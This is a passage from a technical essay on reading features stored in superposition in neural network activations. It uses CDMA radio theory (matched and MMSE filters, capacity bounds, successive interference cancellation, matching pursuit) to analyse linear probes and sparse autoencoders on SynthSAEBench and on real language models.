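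The MMSE filter minimises the average error, so it does little to suppress a strong feature that is very rarely active. Suppose again that the two features have strengths 10 and 1, and that the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Readings are scaled so that the weak feature reads as 1 when it is present. When only the strong feature is present, the filter reads the weak feature as 0.08 if the strong feature is active on 1% of inputs, but as 1.6 if it is active on one input in 10,000. The matched filter's false reading is 2.

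### Reading directions and writing directions

The vector w_i is a writing direction, since it describes what the network adds to the activation when feature i is active. The filter v is a reading direction. A matched filter uses the same vector for both, while the MMSE filter generally does not.

In work on decoding brain recordings, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the reading direction an extraction filter and the writing direction an activation pattern. In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best reading direction is (1, −1). The signal occurs only in the first sensor, so the writing direction is (1,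 0). Someone who assumed that nonzero weights show where the signal occurs would wrongly conclude that both sensors record it.

Their next example uses two classes of measurements whose averages differ only in the first coordinate, and the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. By itself, the second coordinate has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class, but including it raises the classifier's correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92 because it helps cancel the noise in the first.

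Haufe and colleagues prove that for a single reading v · h, the matching writing direction is proportional to Σv. This reverses the MMSE formula: multiplying v = Var(f_i)Σ⁻¹w_i by Σ gives a multiple of w_i. The reading and writing directions coincide for every feature only if the components of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If v responds to a mixture of features, Σv describes how the activation varies with that mixture rather than with a single feature.

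Common probes differ in which of the two directions they use. A difference-of-means probe is the average activation with the property minus the average activation without it. If the other features are independent of the property, their contributions to the two averages cancel, and the difference is a multiple of w_i, which makes the probe a matched filter.

A covariance-corrected probe multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, as linear discriminant analysis does, and gives the MMSE direction. Estimating the covariance matrix takes much more data than estimating the means, because in 768 dimensions it has about 295,000 distinct entries, while the difference of means has 768. These data don't need labels, because using the covariance of all activations instead of the covariance within each group changes only the length of v, not its direction. A researcher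 with few labelled examples can therefore estimate Σ from ordinary text, provided that the text resembles the inputs the probe will read. A cruder correction, which only rescales each dimension separately, is the one that made such a large difference for the lie detector on Gemma-3.

Logistic regression finds the weights and offset that make the labels most probable, without estimating a covariance matrix. It assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of h. If the activations with and without the property follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the weights converge to the MMSE direction as the data grow. For other distributions, the result depends more on examples near the decision threshold, which is useful when the aim is to classify rather than to estimate a strength.

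Correlated features complicate all these probes. Suppose medical diagnoses usually occur in formal text. The difference of means for the diagnosis feature then also contains part of the direction for formality. Correcting for the covariance may not remove the formality component, because the MMSE filter minimises average error and may use formality as additional evidence for a diagnosis. This improves the reading on typical inputs but makes false alarms more likely on formal text about something else.

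### Probes and sparse autoencoders on SynthSAEBench

Comparing readouts on a language model is difficult because nobody has a list of its true features. The true features are known in SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark from the previous section. They also have unequal variances and are correlated, which can make a linear correction worthwhile. Their base firing probabilities follow a power law, as word frequencies do, falling from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

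Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees to imitate concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is active, each parent can have at most one active child at a time, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. In addition to the tree structure, weak random correlations link features. Each activation is exactly a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant vector, so the benchmark tests sparse autoencoders in the setting they were designed for.

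Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents (their term for the entries of z), too few to give each of the 16,384 features its own. They chose this width on the grounds that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, assumes that such an SAE should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

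They scored each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction it matched best, counting any value above zero as a detection. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true occurrences detected. It is more informative than accuracy for rare features, since a detector that never fires would still have high accuracy. The highest mean F1, about 0.88, came from Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. Allowing more latents to fire at once raised recall but lowered precision.

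The researchers also trained a logistic probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using labelled examples from a sample of two million activations. They set each probe's threshold to maximize F1 on a validation set. On average, the probes had a precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974.

The comparison favours the probes, which had labels and individually tuned thresholds, while the SAEs had only activations. The averages also differ slightly, because the SAE score is averaged over latents and several latents can match the same feature. Still, an SAE encoder with a ReLU computes an inner product, adds an offset and fires if the result is positive, so with the probes' weights and offsets it would fire on exactly the same inputs and also score 0.974. Linear readouts good enough to overcome the crosstalk therefore exist, but unsupervised training does not find them. Chanin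 and Garriga-Alonso likewise blame the design and training of SAEs, noting that a narrow SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent.

A rough calculation suggests that the probes do better than matched filters would. In the benchmark, the spread of the crosstalk is 0.20 to 0.25 times an active feature's strength. For a feature active on 1% of inputs, the normal approximation predicts that a matched filter with the true direction and the best threshold would have an F1 of about 0.95 if the spread is 0.20 and 0.85 if it is 0.25. The best SAE scores between these two values and the probes score above both, as expected if the probes partly cancel interference from the most common features. The calculation ignores variation in a feature's strength from one occurrence to the next, which would lower the matched filter's score somewhat.

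Results for particular SAE designs are less stable than the gap between SAEs and probes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another set of runs on the same benchmark, with different settings, in which the best design was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents. With 100 latents active, it explained 95% of the variance, and the mean cosine similarity between true and learned directions was 0.83. The Matryoshka SAE explained 84% but had a similarity of only 0.38. An SAE can thus reconstruct its input well but recover the directions poorly, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found.

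### A sparse autoencoder with matched filters

One SAE design takes its reading rule directly from communication theory. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, call it a matched-filter SAE. Madhow had worked on multiuser detection for CDMA in the 1990s. Their starting point is that a matched filter is optimal only in white noise, so they place a learned linear transformation in front of it:

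$$z = A h + a, \qquad c_j = \max(u_j \cdot z,\, 0), \qquad \hat{h} = B \sum_{j \in S} c_j\, u_j + b$$

The vectors u_j are the dictionary entries, all of length 1, and S contains the k entries with the largest c_j. The matrices A and B, the offsets a and b, and the dictionary are learned together, mainly by minimising the reconstruction error. Each u_j is both the reading and the writing direction for entry j in the transformed space, but in the original space the reading direction is Aᵀu_j and the writing direction is Bu_j.

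An ordinary SAE can learn separate encoder and decoder directions for each latent. In this design, if B is invertible, a single matrix AᵀB⁻¹ turns every writing direction into the corresponding reading direction. MMSE filters for uncorrelated features have the same structure, with Σ⁻¹ as the shared matrix. The design would match them, apart from scale, if A were the inverse square root of Σ and B were the square root of Σ. The training objective doesn't require this, so the learned transformation doesn't have to whiten the activations.

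The transformation matters for performance. When Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues removed A and B, probes trained on the SAE's outputs became significantly less accurate. They tested the full design mainly on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, by training classifiers that could use only a few SAE latents. On the 36 classification tasks from SAEBench, a standard suite of SAE tests, the full design outperformed the available SAEs of the same dictionary size at both layers. Some of those SAEs had been trained on different data and for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

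On a broader set of 113 datasets, the gains were marginal, and with a larger dictionary an existing Matryoshka SAE did better at one of the two layers. These broader results deserve more weight because Chanin found the 113-dataset test the most reliable of six ways of scoring SAEs, judged by random variation, agreement with known features and ability to separate different designs. Even so, the test distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

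## How many features can be stored and how many can be active

In the example layer, with 34 of 16,384 features active in 768 dimensions, a matched filter produces about 143 false alarms per input. Reducing the number of active features would lower this count far more than shrinking the dictionary would.

Suppose one false alarm per input is acceptable on average. With a threshold at half a feature's strength, each inactive feature can then be allowed a probability of about 1/N of crossing it. Under the normal approximation, this requires a signal-to-interference ratio γ of about 59. Without noise, a matched filter's ratio is d/k, so 13 features can be active. If the layer stored a billion features, about 61,000 times as many, the required ratio would rise only to 144, and five features could still be active. The normal distribution's tail shrinks roughly as e^(−γ/8), so the required ratio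 grows no faster than about 8 ln N.

### User capacity

Radio engineers fix the ratio γ that each user needs and calculate how many users per chip the channel can carry, which Tse and Hanly call the user capacity. The formulas in the previous section give this capacity for random codes and vanishing noise. The matched filter's ratio becomes 1/β, so the load β must stay below 1/γ. The decorrelator reaches any ratio as long as the load is below 1. For the MMSE filter, setting σ² = 0 gives γ = (1 + γ)/β, so the load can rise to 1 + 1/γ.

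| Required ratio γ | Matched filter | Decorrelator | MMSE filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 59 | 0.017 | 1 | 1.017 |

The MMSE filter always carries exactly one more user per chip than the matched filter. This raises capacity by only 10% when the required ratio γ is 0.1, but multiplies it by 60 when γ is 59. Tse and Hanly also express the result as an effective bandwidth, the number of dimensions each user takes up, which is γ for the matched filter, 1 for the decorrelator and γ/(1 + γ) for the MMSE filter. A feature that needs a ratio of 59 therefore occupies 59 dimensions with a matched filter and slightly less than one with an MMSE filter.

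Noise reduces these capacities. For the matched filter, the maximum load falls to 1/γ − σ²/P, where σ² is the noise variance and P is the power of an active feature. If σ² is only 1% of P, the number of features that can be active in the example layer falls from 13 to 5.

When all users transmit, better codes can replace a better receiver. With Welch-bound-equality (WBE) sequences, a matched filter has a signal-to-interference ratio of 1/(β − 1) and a capacity of 1 + 1/γ, the same capacity as the MMSE filter. Better codes help much less with features because only a few features are active at a time.

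A probe or a sparse autoencoder's encoder cannot adapt its filter to the set of active features, so its capacity is close to that of the matched filter.

### The gap between linear and optimal receivers

*Spectral Efficiency of CDMA with Random Spreading* (Verdú and Shamai, 1999) compares linear receivers with the optimal receiver by spectral efficiency, the total number of bits per chip that users can transmit reliably. The optimal receiver decodes all users jointly, whereas a linear receiver uses a filter to isolate each user's signal and decodes it separately.

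The gap between the MMSE receiver and the optimal one depends on whether the load is below 1. At loads of 1 or more, it grows without bound as the noise falls. At lower loads, it approaches a fixed limit, which their formulas put at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\beta} - \frac{\beta}{2\ln 2} \;\text{ bits per chip}$$

The limit is about 1 bit at a load of 0.9, 0.14 bits at 0.5 and less than 0.001 bits at 0.044, the active load of the example layer.

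When the load β is below 1, the MMSE filter approaches the decorrelator as the noise falls. Its signal-to-interference ratio keeps rising, so the bit rate grows as fast as with optimal decoding. When β is above 1, no decorrelator exists, and the MMSE filter's ratio levels off at 1/(β − 1) however weak the noise is. The optimal receiver's total rate keeps growing. The matched filter's ratio levels off at every load, and Verdú and Shamai show that its spectral efficiency with random codes never exceeds 0.72 bits per chip.

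At low active loads, such as that of the example layer, a linear filter can therefore measure feature strengths almost as well as any other method once the active features are known. The main benefit of nonlinear decoding at these loads is identifying those features.

Spectral efficiency also assumes long error-correcting codes, which features don't have. A calculation of how many dimensions features need must drop this assumption and require the decoder to identify which features are active.

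### One linear readout for every set of active features

The strictest requirement on a linear readout is that it work for every possible set of active features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng give each of N features one writing direction w_i and one reading direction v_i. Each reading must be within ε of the feature's true strength for every set of up to k active features, with any strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that a width d of order k² log N is enough and that order (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary.

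The proof of the upper bound uses random directions whose components are +1/√d or −1/√d, with matched filters to read them. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms is likely to stray from its average, two such directions overlap by more than μ with a probability of at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so at a width of about 4 ln N/μ² some choice of directions keeps every overlap below μ. The crosstalk from k features is then at most kμ. Choosing μ = ε/k keeps it below ε and gives

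$$d \approx \frac{4k^2 \ln N}{\epsilon^2}$$

With 34 of 16,384 features active and an error of at most one half, the guarantee requires about 179,000 dimensions. It is useless at this size, since 16,384 dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own axis. In 768 dimensions, it covers only two active features.

The proof of the lower bound uses the N × N table of inner products v_i · w_j, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries that must be close to 1. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about N/(4k) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem on the number of links in a network then implies that there are enough of these pairs for 2k features to each change the same other feature's reading by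 more than ε/k. At least k of these changes have the same sign, so if those k features are active together at full strength, their crosstalk exceeds ε.

This argument holds only when N is larger than about 5k³/ε². For k = 34 and ε = 1/2, that threshold is about 786,000 features, so the lower bound applies to a layer that stores a million features but not to the example layer.

Adding an offset and an activation function such as a ReLU does not change the order of growth, even for binary features. Such a function never reverses the ranking of two readings, so if its output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear reading does too. The antipodal pair is consistent with this result, because its ReLU readout works when either feature is active alone but fails when both are active.

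Crosstalk depends only on the overlaps between reading and writing directions, and Garg and colleagues show that other overlaps can be misleading. They start with nearly orthogonal directions, then add one fixed vector to every writing direction and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading direction. The writing directions then all point almost the same way, but the readouts remain accurate if the layer is wide enough. This construction requires long vectors and is impossible if all reading and writing directions have length 1 and ε is small. Large overlaps between a sparse autoencoder's decoder directions therefore do not by themselves show that a layer holds too many features to read accurately.

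### A typical set of active features

Vompa sets a weaker requirement for matched filters. Choose the set of active features first and then draw all the directions at random. The readings for all N features must be within ε of the true strengths with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Without noise, it is sufficient that

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

The crosstalk on one feature has a variance of at most k/d, and Vompa proves that its magnitude exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Summing this bound over all N features and requiring the total to be at most δ gives the condition above. The strengths may follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that does not depend on the directions.

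With ε = 1/2 and a failure probability of 10%, the condition requires about 3,450 dimensions for the 34 active features, instead of 179,000. In 768 dimensions, it allows seven active features. The normal approximation gave one false alarm in about ten inputs for ten active features, so the guarantee is not much stricter than necessary. Vompa's condition on noise depends similarly on dictionary size, since the tolerable noise level falls only as 1/√(log N).

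Both scalings predate the work on language models. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, derived them for sets of symbols stored as sums of random code vectors. They call the need to keep k far below √d a significant practical limitation. But if the decoder only has to work for an arbitrary set chosen in advance, k can grow almost in proportion to d.

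A trained network has one fixed dictionary and many sets of active features, the reverse of Vompa's setting. But if each set fails for a fraction δ of random dictionaries, random dictionaries fail on an average fraction δ of the sets. So if δ is small, most random dictionaries work for most sets. Training might still produce a dictionary that fails on sets that occur unusually often, because training determines both the features' directions and which features tend to be active together.

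### Sparse decoding

A nonlinear decoder can work for every set of up to k active features with far fewer dimensions, because it fits one sparse list of strengths to the whole activation instead of reading each feature separately. Basis pursuit picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce h exactly. Garg and colleagues quote a compressed-sensing result from 2006 that, with suitable directions, this method exactly recovers every list with up to k nonzero strengths at a width of order k log(N/k).

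The standard proof first shows that if d is several times larger than 2k, a given group of 2k random directions is very likely to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that every combination of them has about the length it would have if they were exactly orthogonal. The probability of failure falls exponentially with d. The logarithm of the number of such groups is of order k log(N/k), so a width d of that order is enough for all of them to be nearly orthogonal at once.

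Under the length condition, only one list with at most k nonzero strengths can produce a given activation. If two different lists did, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would produce the zero vector, which the condition rules out.

Basis pursuit must also avoid less sparse alternatives. Any alternative with an equal or smaller sum of absolute strengths cannot add more to the inactive features than it removes from the active ones. At least half of the total change therefore falls on at most k features, and under a sufficiently strict length condition, such a change must alter h. Vompa cites a version that allows the squared length of any combination of 2k directions to be off by at most 41%.

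### Why the three widths are compatible

| Active sets covered | Decoder | Sufficient width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Every set | One fixed linear readout | k² log N |
| A typical set | Matched filters | k log N |
| Every set | Sparse nonlinear decoding | k log(N/k) |

Shi and colleagues note that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors. Here, the two linear results differ only in how many sets of active features they cover. The example layer has about 10^105 possible sets of 34 active features, a number whose logarithm is roughly k log(N/k). For one set, a matched filter fails with a probability of about e^(−dε²/(2k)) times the number of features. Making this probability small takes a width of order k log N for one set, and about k times that width for all sets at once.

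Sparse decoding avoids the second factor of k because its failure probability for a group of directions is about e^(−cd), where c is a constant. The exponent does not shrink as k grows, so covering every set requires far fewer dimensions.

The worst sets for a linear readout are also extremely unusual. The lower bound relies on k features whose crosstalk on a single reading has the same sign, so the total grows in proportion to k. In a typical set, the total grows only as √k. The width needed to keep crosstalk small grows as the square of this total, which gives k² for the worst sets and k for typical ones. These widths cover only storing and reading features, and networks need additional width to compute new features from the stored ones.

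### On-off random access

To tell which decoder works in a layer of a given size, we need constants as well as orders of growth. Fletcher and colleagues give explicit constants for on-off random access, the radio problem closest to finding the active features. Their criterion for success is that the probability of any mistake about which users transmitted approaches zero as the system grows.

Their signals are complex numbers, so the logarithmic term is twice as large in the real-valued versions below. The formulas assume random codes and very little noise, and the one for the matched filter also assumes equal strengths. The last column applies them to 34 active features out of 16,384.

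| Decoder | Dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched filter with a threshold | 2k(√ln(N − k) + √ln k)² | 1,695 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | about 4k ln N | 1,320 |
| Lasso | 2k ln(N − k) + k + 1 | 695 |
| Exhaustive search | k + 1 | 35 |

Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one feature at a time and removes its contribution before choosing the next. The lasso balances the squared reconstruction error against the sum of the absolute feature strengths, as the training objective of a standard sparse autoencoder does. The widths for the matched filter and matching pursuit are sufficient, though simulations suggest that matching pursuit may need only half as many dimensions. The lasso's width is both sufficient and necessary in the limit of large systems.

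Exhaustive search tries every set of k directions until one reproduces the activation. Without noise, k + 1 dimensions are enough to identify the right set, because different sets of k random directions then span different subspaces. In k dimensions or fewer, any k of the directions span the whole space, so every set fits. With 10^105 sets to try, the method shows only what is possible in principle.

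The example layer's 768 dimensions are enough for the lasso but less than half of what the matched filter needs. More signal power would not help the matched filter, because its crosstalk grows with the signal, an effect Fletcher and colleagues call self-noise. In their analysis, noise multiplies the width the matched filter needs by 1 + 1/SNR, where the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the total signal energy divided by the total noise energy. This factor approaches 1 as the SNR rises, so the required width never falls below its noiseless value.

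Noise also limits the gain from a better decoder. At an SNR of 1, the matched filter needs about 3,390 dimensions, and even exhaustive search needs about 694. That is a ratio of about 5, compared with 48 without noise.

Unequal feature strengths increase the gain. The width the matched filter needs is inversely proportional to the power of the weakest active feature relative to the average, so a feature with a quarter of the average power makes it need four times as many dimensions. When noise is negligible, the widths needed for matching pursuit and the lasso do not depend on this ratio, although strong features would mask weak ones if their interference were not accounted for.

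Simulations confirm the advantage in small systems. With 100 users, an average of ten active and an SNR of 100, Fletcher and colleagues found that the matched filter needed about 210 complex dimensions, and matching pursuit about 85, to miss only 1% of active users at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per inactive user. Since 100 dimensions are enough to give every user an orthogonal code, only matching pursuit benefited from superposition at this size.

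### The active load of real models

The active load of 0.044 in SynthSAEBench follows from the firing probabilities its designers chose. Nobody can measure a language model's active load directly without a complete list of its features.

The number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder is a poor substitute for the number of active features, because the researcher who trains the autoencoder sets it, either directly or through the sparsity penalty. Vompa allowed 32 active latents both for Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 2,560-dimensional activations, and for the image encoder CLIP ViT-Base, which has 768 dimensions. Treating these latents as the active features would give loads of 0.013 and 0.042 active features per dimension.

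With a standard TopK autoencoder, the 32 latents explained only 70% of the variance in CLIP, so either more features were active or the dictionary was inaccurate. In Qwen3-4B they explained 99.9%, but replacing the activations with the reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss from 1.98 to 2.08. The small unexplained part therefore contained information the model uses. Explained variance is a particularly weak measure of reconstruction quality here because a few extremely strong activations can account for most of the variance.

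The number of active features is uncertain enough to change which decoder would work. If Qwen3-4B stored a million features in 2,560 dimensions, with random directions, equal strengths and no noise, then by the formulas above a matched filter could identify up to about 40 active features and the lasso up to about 89. A matched filter, which is a simple linear readout, would therefore be enough for 32 active features, but even the lasso would fail with 320.

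A probe can provide an upper estimate of the load. Suppose its readings on inputs without the feature have a standard deviation of 0.2 times the difference between its average readings with and without the feature. If the probe is a matched filter and directions are effectively random, crosstalk alone would produce this spread at a load of 0.2², or 0.04. Noise also contributes to the spread, so the true load is probably lower.

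This estimate is relative to the strength of the probed feature. A feature half as strong would have twice the relative spread, and so an effective load of 0.16. A layer that is lightly loaded for its strong features can therefore be heavily loaded for its weak ones.

### When cancellation can help

For 16,384 equally strong features in 768 dimensions, the formulas give a limit of about 16 active features for the matched filter and about 37 for the lasso. Under the normal approximation, the matched filter makes at least one error on about one input in six when 16 features are active, even at the best threshold. When far fewer are active, errors are so rare that cancellation has little to correct. Between the two limits, cancellation can help a great deal because the active features are identifiable but crosstalk makes a linear readout unreliable.

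The benchmark's average of 34 active features is near the upper end of this range. Many inputs will have more than 37, and the lasso would not reliably identify the active features on those. Other nonlinear decoders might do better, because exhaustive search shows that the activation still contains the information needed to identify them.

All these limits assume that the decoder knows the feature directions exactly. On the benchmark, the TopK autoencoder run that came closest to the true directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with them. Subtracting a feature along a direction with this similarity leaves about 31% of its power behind, even if the decoder chooses the best strength. A decoder that identified the active features perfectly would therefore reduce the crosstalk variance by a factor of only about three. For a matched-filter reading of the example layer, this is equivalent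 to having about 11 active features instead of 34.

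## Successive interference cancellation and matching pursuit

Subtracting the other active features can remove most of their crosstalk, even with imperfect directions. The simplest method is successive interference cancellation, in which a receiver decodes the strongest signal, subtracts it from the sum and repeats this on what is left. This receiver subtracts only the signals it detects in the current input, whereas a fixed filter has to allow for every feature that might be active.

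### Subtracting the strongest signal first

The procedure keeps a residual r, which starts out as the whole activation h.

1. Take the inner product of r with each candidate direction and choose the signal that appears strongest.
2. Estimate the strength a of that signal.
3. Subtract a times its direction from r.
4. Return to step 1 with the new residual, and stop when no reading exceeds a chosen threshold.

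In the near-far example, features of strength 10 and 1 have an overlap of 0.2, and a matched filter reads the weak one as 3. With cancellation, the receiver first reads the strong feature as 10.2 and subtracts 10.2w_s. This leaves w_w − 0.2w_s, from which it reads the weak feature as 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. If the weak feature is absent, the first reading is exactly 10, the subtraction leaves nothing, and the weak feature reads 0 instead of 2. A threshold of 0.5 now correctly determines whether the weak feature is present in both cases.

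Interference cancellation also doesn't depend on how often the strong feature is active, whereas the best fixed filter does little to suppress a strong feature that is rarely active.

The missing 0.04 comes from the error in the first reading. The receiver subtracted 0.2 too much along w_s, and a fifth of that excess lies along w_w. A radio receiver can often avoid this error. If the strong user's symbol is known to arrive as either +10 or −10, the receiver rounds 10.2 to 10 and subtracts the signal exactly. Features aren't limited to a known set of strengths, so anyone reading them has to subtract the reading with its error.

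### Why unequal powers help

The first signal decoded gets no benefit from cancellation, because all the others are still present. If every user has the same power and needs the same signal-to-interference ratio γ, the first user limits the system to the load that an ordinary matched filter can support. Lin and Lin (2001), in *On optimal power distribution for successive interference cancellation (SIC) for wideband CDMA*, observe that a conventional receiver performs best when all users arrive with equal power, while a cancelling receiver performs better with unequal powers.

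The difference can be large. Suppose two users share a channel without spreading codes, one with the same power as the noise and the other with 100 times as much. A receiver that treats the strong user as noise can get at most 0.014 bits per symbol from the weak one. If it decodes and subtracts the strong user first, the weak user can send 1 bit per symbol, as if it were alone, but the strong user must reduce its rate from 6.7 to 5.7 bits per symbol so that the receiver can decode it despite the weak user's interference.

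With many users, one can work out the best powers by starting from the weakest, which the receiver decodes last. By then only noise is left, so this user needs a power of γσ². Each stronger user must also overcome the crosstalk of all the weaker ones. With random codes, and with users numbered from the weakest upwards, this gives

$$p_j = \gamma\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_{j-1}}{d}\right), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p_{j+1} = \left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{d}\right)p_j$$

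Each user's power is a fixed multiple of the next weaker user's, so power grows exponentially from the weakest user to the strongest. Lázaro (2016) reports in *Decentralized Power Control for Slotted Spread Spectrum Aloha with Successive Interference Cancellation* that Viterbi proved in 1990 that this profile is optimal for a fixed number of CDMA users with equal data rates. *On the Usefulness of Outer-Loop Power Control with Successive Interference Cancellation* (2002) also describes a geometric distribution of received powers as the condition for equal performance.

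In the example layer, with 768 dimensions and a required ratio of 59, each feature would have to be 3.8% stronger than the next weaker one. The strongest of 34 active features would then be 3.4 times as strong as the weakest. With cancellation, every feature would have a ratio of 59 when it was decoded, whereas a matched filter without cancellation would give the weakest a ratio of only 4.8. If the features were equally strong and there were no noise, the matched filter could support 13 active features.

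Supporting more features in this way soon requires a wide range of strengths. For 68 active features, the strongest would have to be 12 times as strong as the weakest.

In random access, a base station cannot assign ranks because it doesn't know who will transmit. Lázaro therefore lets each user draw its power at random, and derives the distribution that gives all users the same ratio during cancellation. The density is proportional to 1/p between a minimum and a maximum power, so the powers are uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale. For real-valued signals, the load that such a system supports is approximately

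$$\frac{k}{d} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{p_{\max}}{p_{\min}}$$

This is the closer model for features, whose strengths vary from input to input without coordination. Whether a language model's feature strengths are spread this widely is an empirical question. Mean feature strengths in the SynthSAEBench benchmark range only from 4 to 5, which is much closer to the equal powers that suit a conventional receiver.

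### How errors spread

Each subtraction relies on the decisions before it. *Lattice Coding for Downlink Multiuser Transmission* (2019) warns that an error for one user can propagate to every user decoded later, and that poor channel estimates can put the users in the wrong decoding order. Lázaro's analysis assumes that when the receiver fails to decode one user, it loses all the weaker ones too.

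If a user sends −1 and the receiver decides on +1, the subtraction leaves −2, which doubles the interfering signal and quadruples its power. With features, a false alarm introduces new interference. Suppose only the weak feature in the near-far example is active, but the receiver decides that the strong one is active too and subtracts 10w_s. The weak feature's reading falls from 1 to −1, and the receiver misses it. Missing a strong feature does less damage because its crosstalk stays the same.

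One remedy is to subtract less when the decision is uncertain. *Multiple-Candidate Successive Interference Cancellation with Widely-Linear Processing for MAI and Jamming Suppression* (2014) mentions soft and partial cancellation as ways to limit the spread of errors. If the strong feature is equally likely to be present or absent, subtracting 5w_s leaves an error of 1 in the weak reading in both cases. Guessing whether the feature is present leaves an error of 0 or 2, which doubles the mean squared error.

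Even correct decisions leave some interference if the receiver's codes are slightly wrong. Lázaro models this by letting a fraction α of each decoded user's power remain. In his numerical example, the required ratio is 1 and the strongest users have four times the power of the noise. His formulas give a load of 2.77 users per chip with perfect cancellation and 1.5 without cancellation.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs on SynthSAEBench, the best SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the true directions, which corresponds to α = 0.39. At that value, the load in Lázaro's example would be about 2.0, so codebook errors of this size would remove about 60% of the benefit of cancellation.

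### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993 as a way to approximate signals, is the same procedure for unknown strengths. At each step it chooses the direction w_j with the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as the strength, and subtracts:

$$j = \arg\max_i\, (w_i \cdot r), \qquad a = w_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - a\,w_j$$

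The new residual is orthogonal to w_j, and its squared length is smaller by a². Another step therefore never increases the reconstruction error, even when it subtracts the wrong feature.

In the near-far example, matching pursuit gives the strengths 10.2 and 0.96 calculated above. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the strengths of all chosen features after each step, which gives exactly 10 and 1.

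A short argument shows when the greedy choice is certain to be right. Suppose that no two directions overlap by more than μ, and that the strongest of the k active features has strength f. Its reading is at least f(1 − (k − 1)μ), and no inactive feature's reading can exceed fkμ. The largest reading therefore belongs to an active feature if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

If each step picks the feature with the largest absolute reading, the same argument applies to every later step, because the residual is still a combination of active directions. For μ = 0.15, the argument guarantees success only when three or fewer features are active.

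Typical inputs are far easier than this worst case. With 34 equally strong features active in 768 dimensions, the normal approximation gives active features a highest reading of about 1.43 and a lowest of about 0.57, while the highest reading among the 16,350 inactive features is about 0.84. A threshold cannot separate active from inactive features, because some inactive features have higher readings than some active ones. But the first step of matching pursuit succeeds as long as the highest reading belongs to an active feature, which it almost always does.

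If the subtractions are accurate, crosstalk also falls as the procedure continues. With 17 features left, the highest reading of an inactive feature has fallen to about 0.59. Equal strengths are less of an obstacle for features than for radio users, because the decoder can start with whichever feature's reading crosstalk has raised the most. This agrees with the simulations of on-off random access mentioned earlier, which suggest that orthogonal matching pursuit would need roughly 660 dimensions for this case.

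### Cancellation with known random codes

Kleyko and colleagues tested cancellation in hyperdimensional computing, where the decoder has the exact codebook. They stored sequences of symbols as sums of random 500-dimensional vectors with entries of +1 and −1, and permuted each vector's entries to mark its symbol's position. Every combination of symbol and position therefore had its own direction, and all the active ones had the same strength. They used alphabets of 5, 15 or 100 symbols and compared ten decoders by how many bits per dimension each recovered.

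| Alphabet | Best earlier rate | Best new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 symbols | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 symbols | 0.60 | 1.26 |

The best new decoders combined the lasso with cancellation. They ran the lasso, kept the symbol decoded with the most confidence, subtracted its contribution and ran the lasso again on the remainder. The earlier rates came from simpler decoders, so the table shows the joint effect of sparse decoding and cancellation. The combined decoders also beat the lasso alone for all three alphabets, so cancellation did contribute.

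At these rates, the sums were much more crowded than the example layer. To carry 1.26 bits per dimension in 500 dimensions, a sequence drawn from an alphabet of 100 symbols needs at least 95 positions, so at least 95 of 9,500 directions were active. The decoders also used the facts that every position held exactly one symbol and that every strength was 1. Someone reading neural activations would not have this information.

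In the experiments, subtracting the guesses for all the other symbols at once worked well until the initial guesses fell below a critical accuracy. Performance then collapsed because wrong subtractions added noise, which caused further errors. Subtracting one symbol at a time, most confident first, extended the range of near-perfect decoding and made the decline more gradual. Kleyko and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between the best and second-best match.

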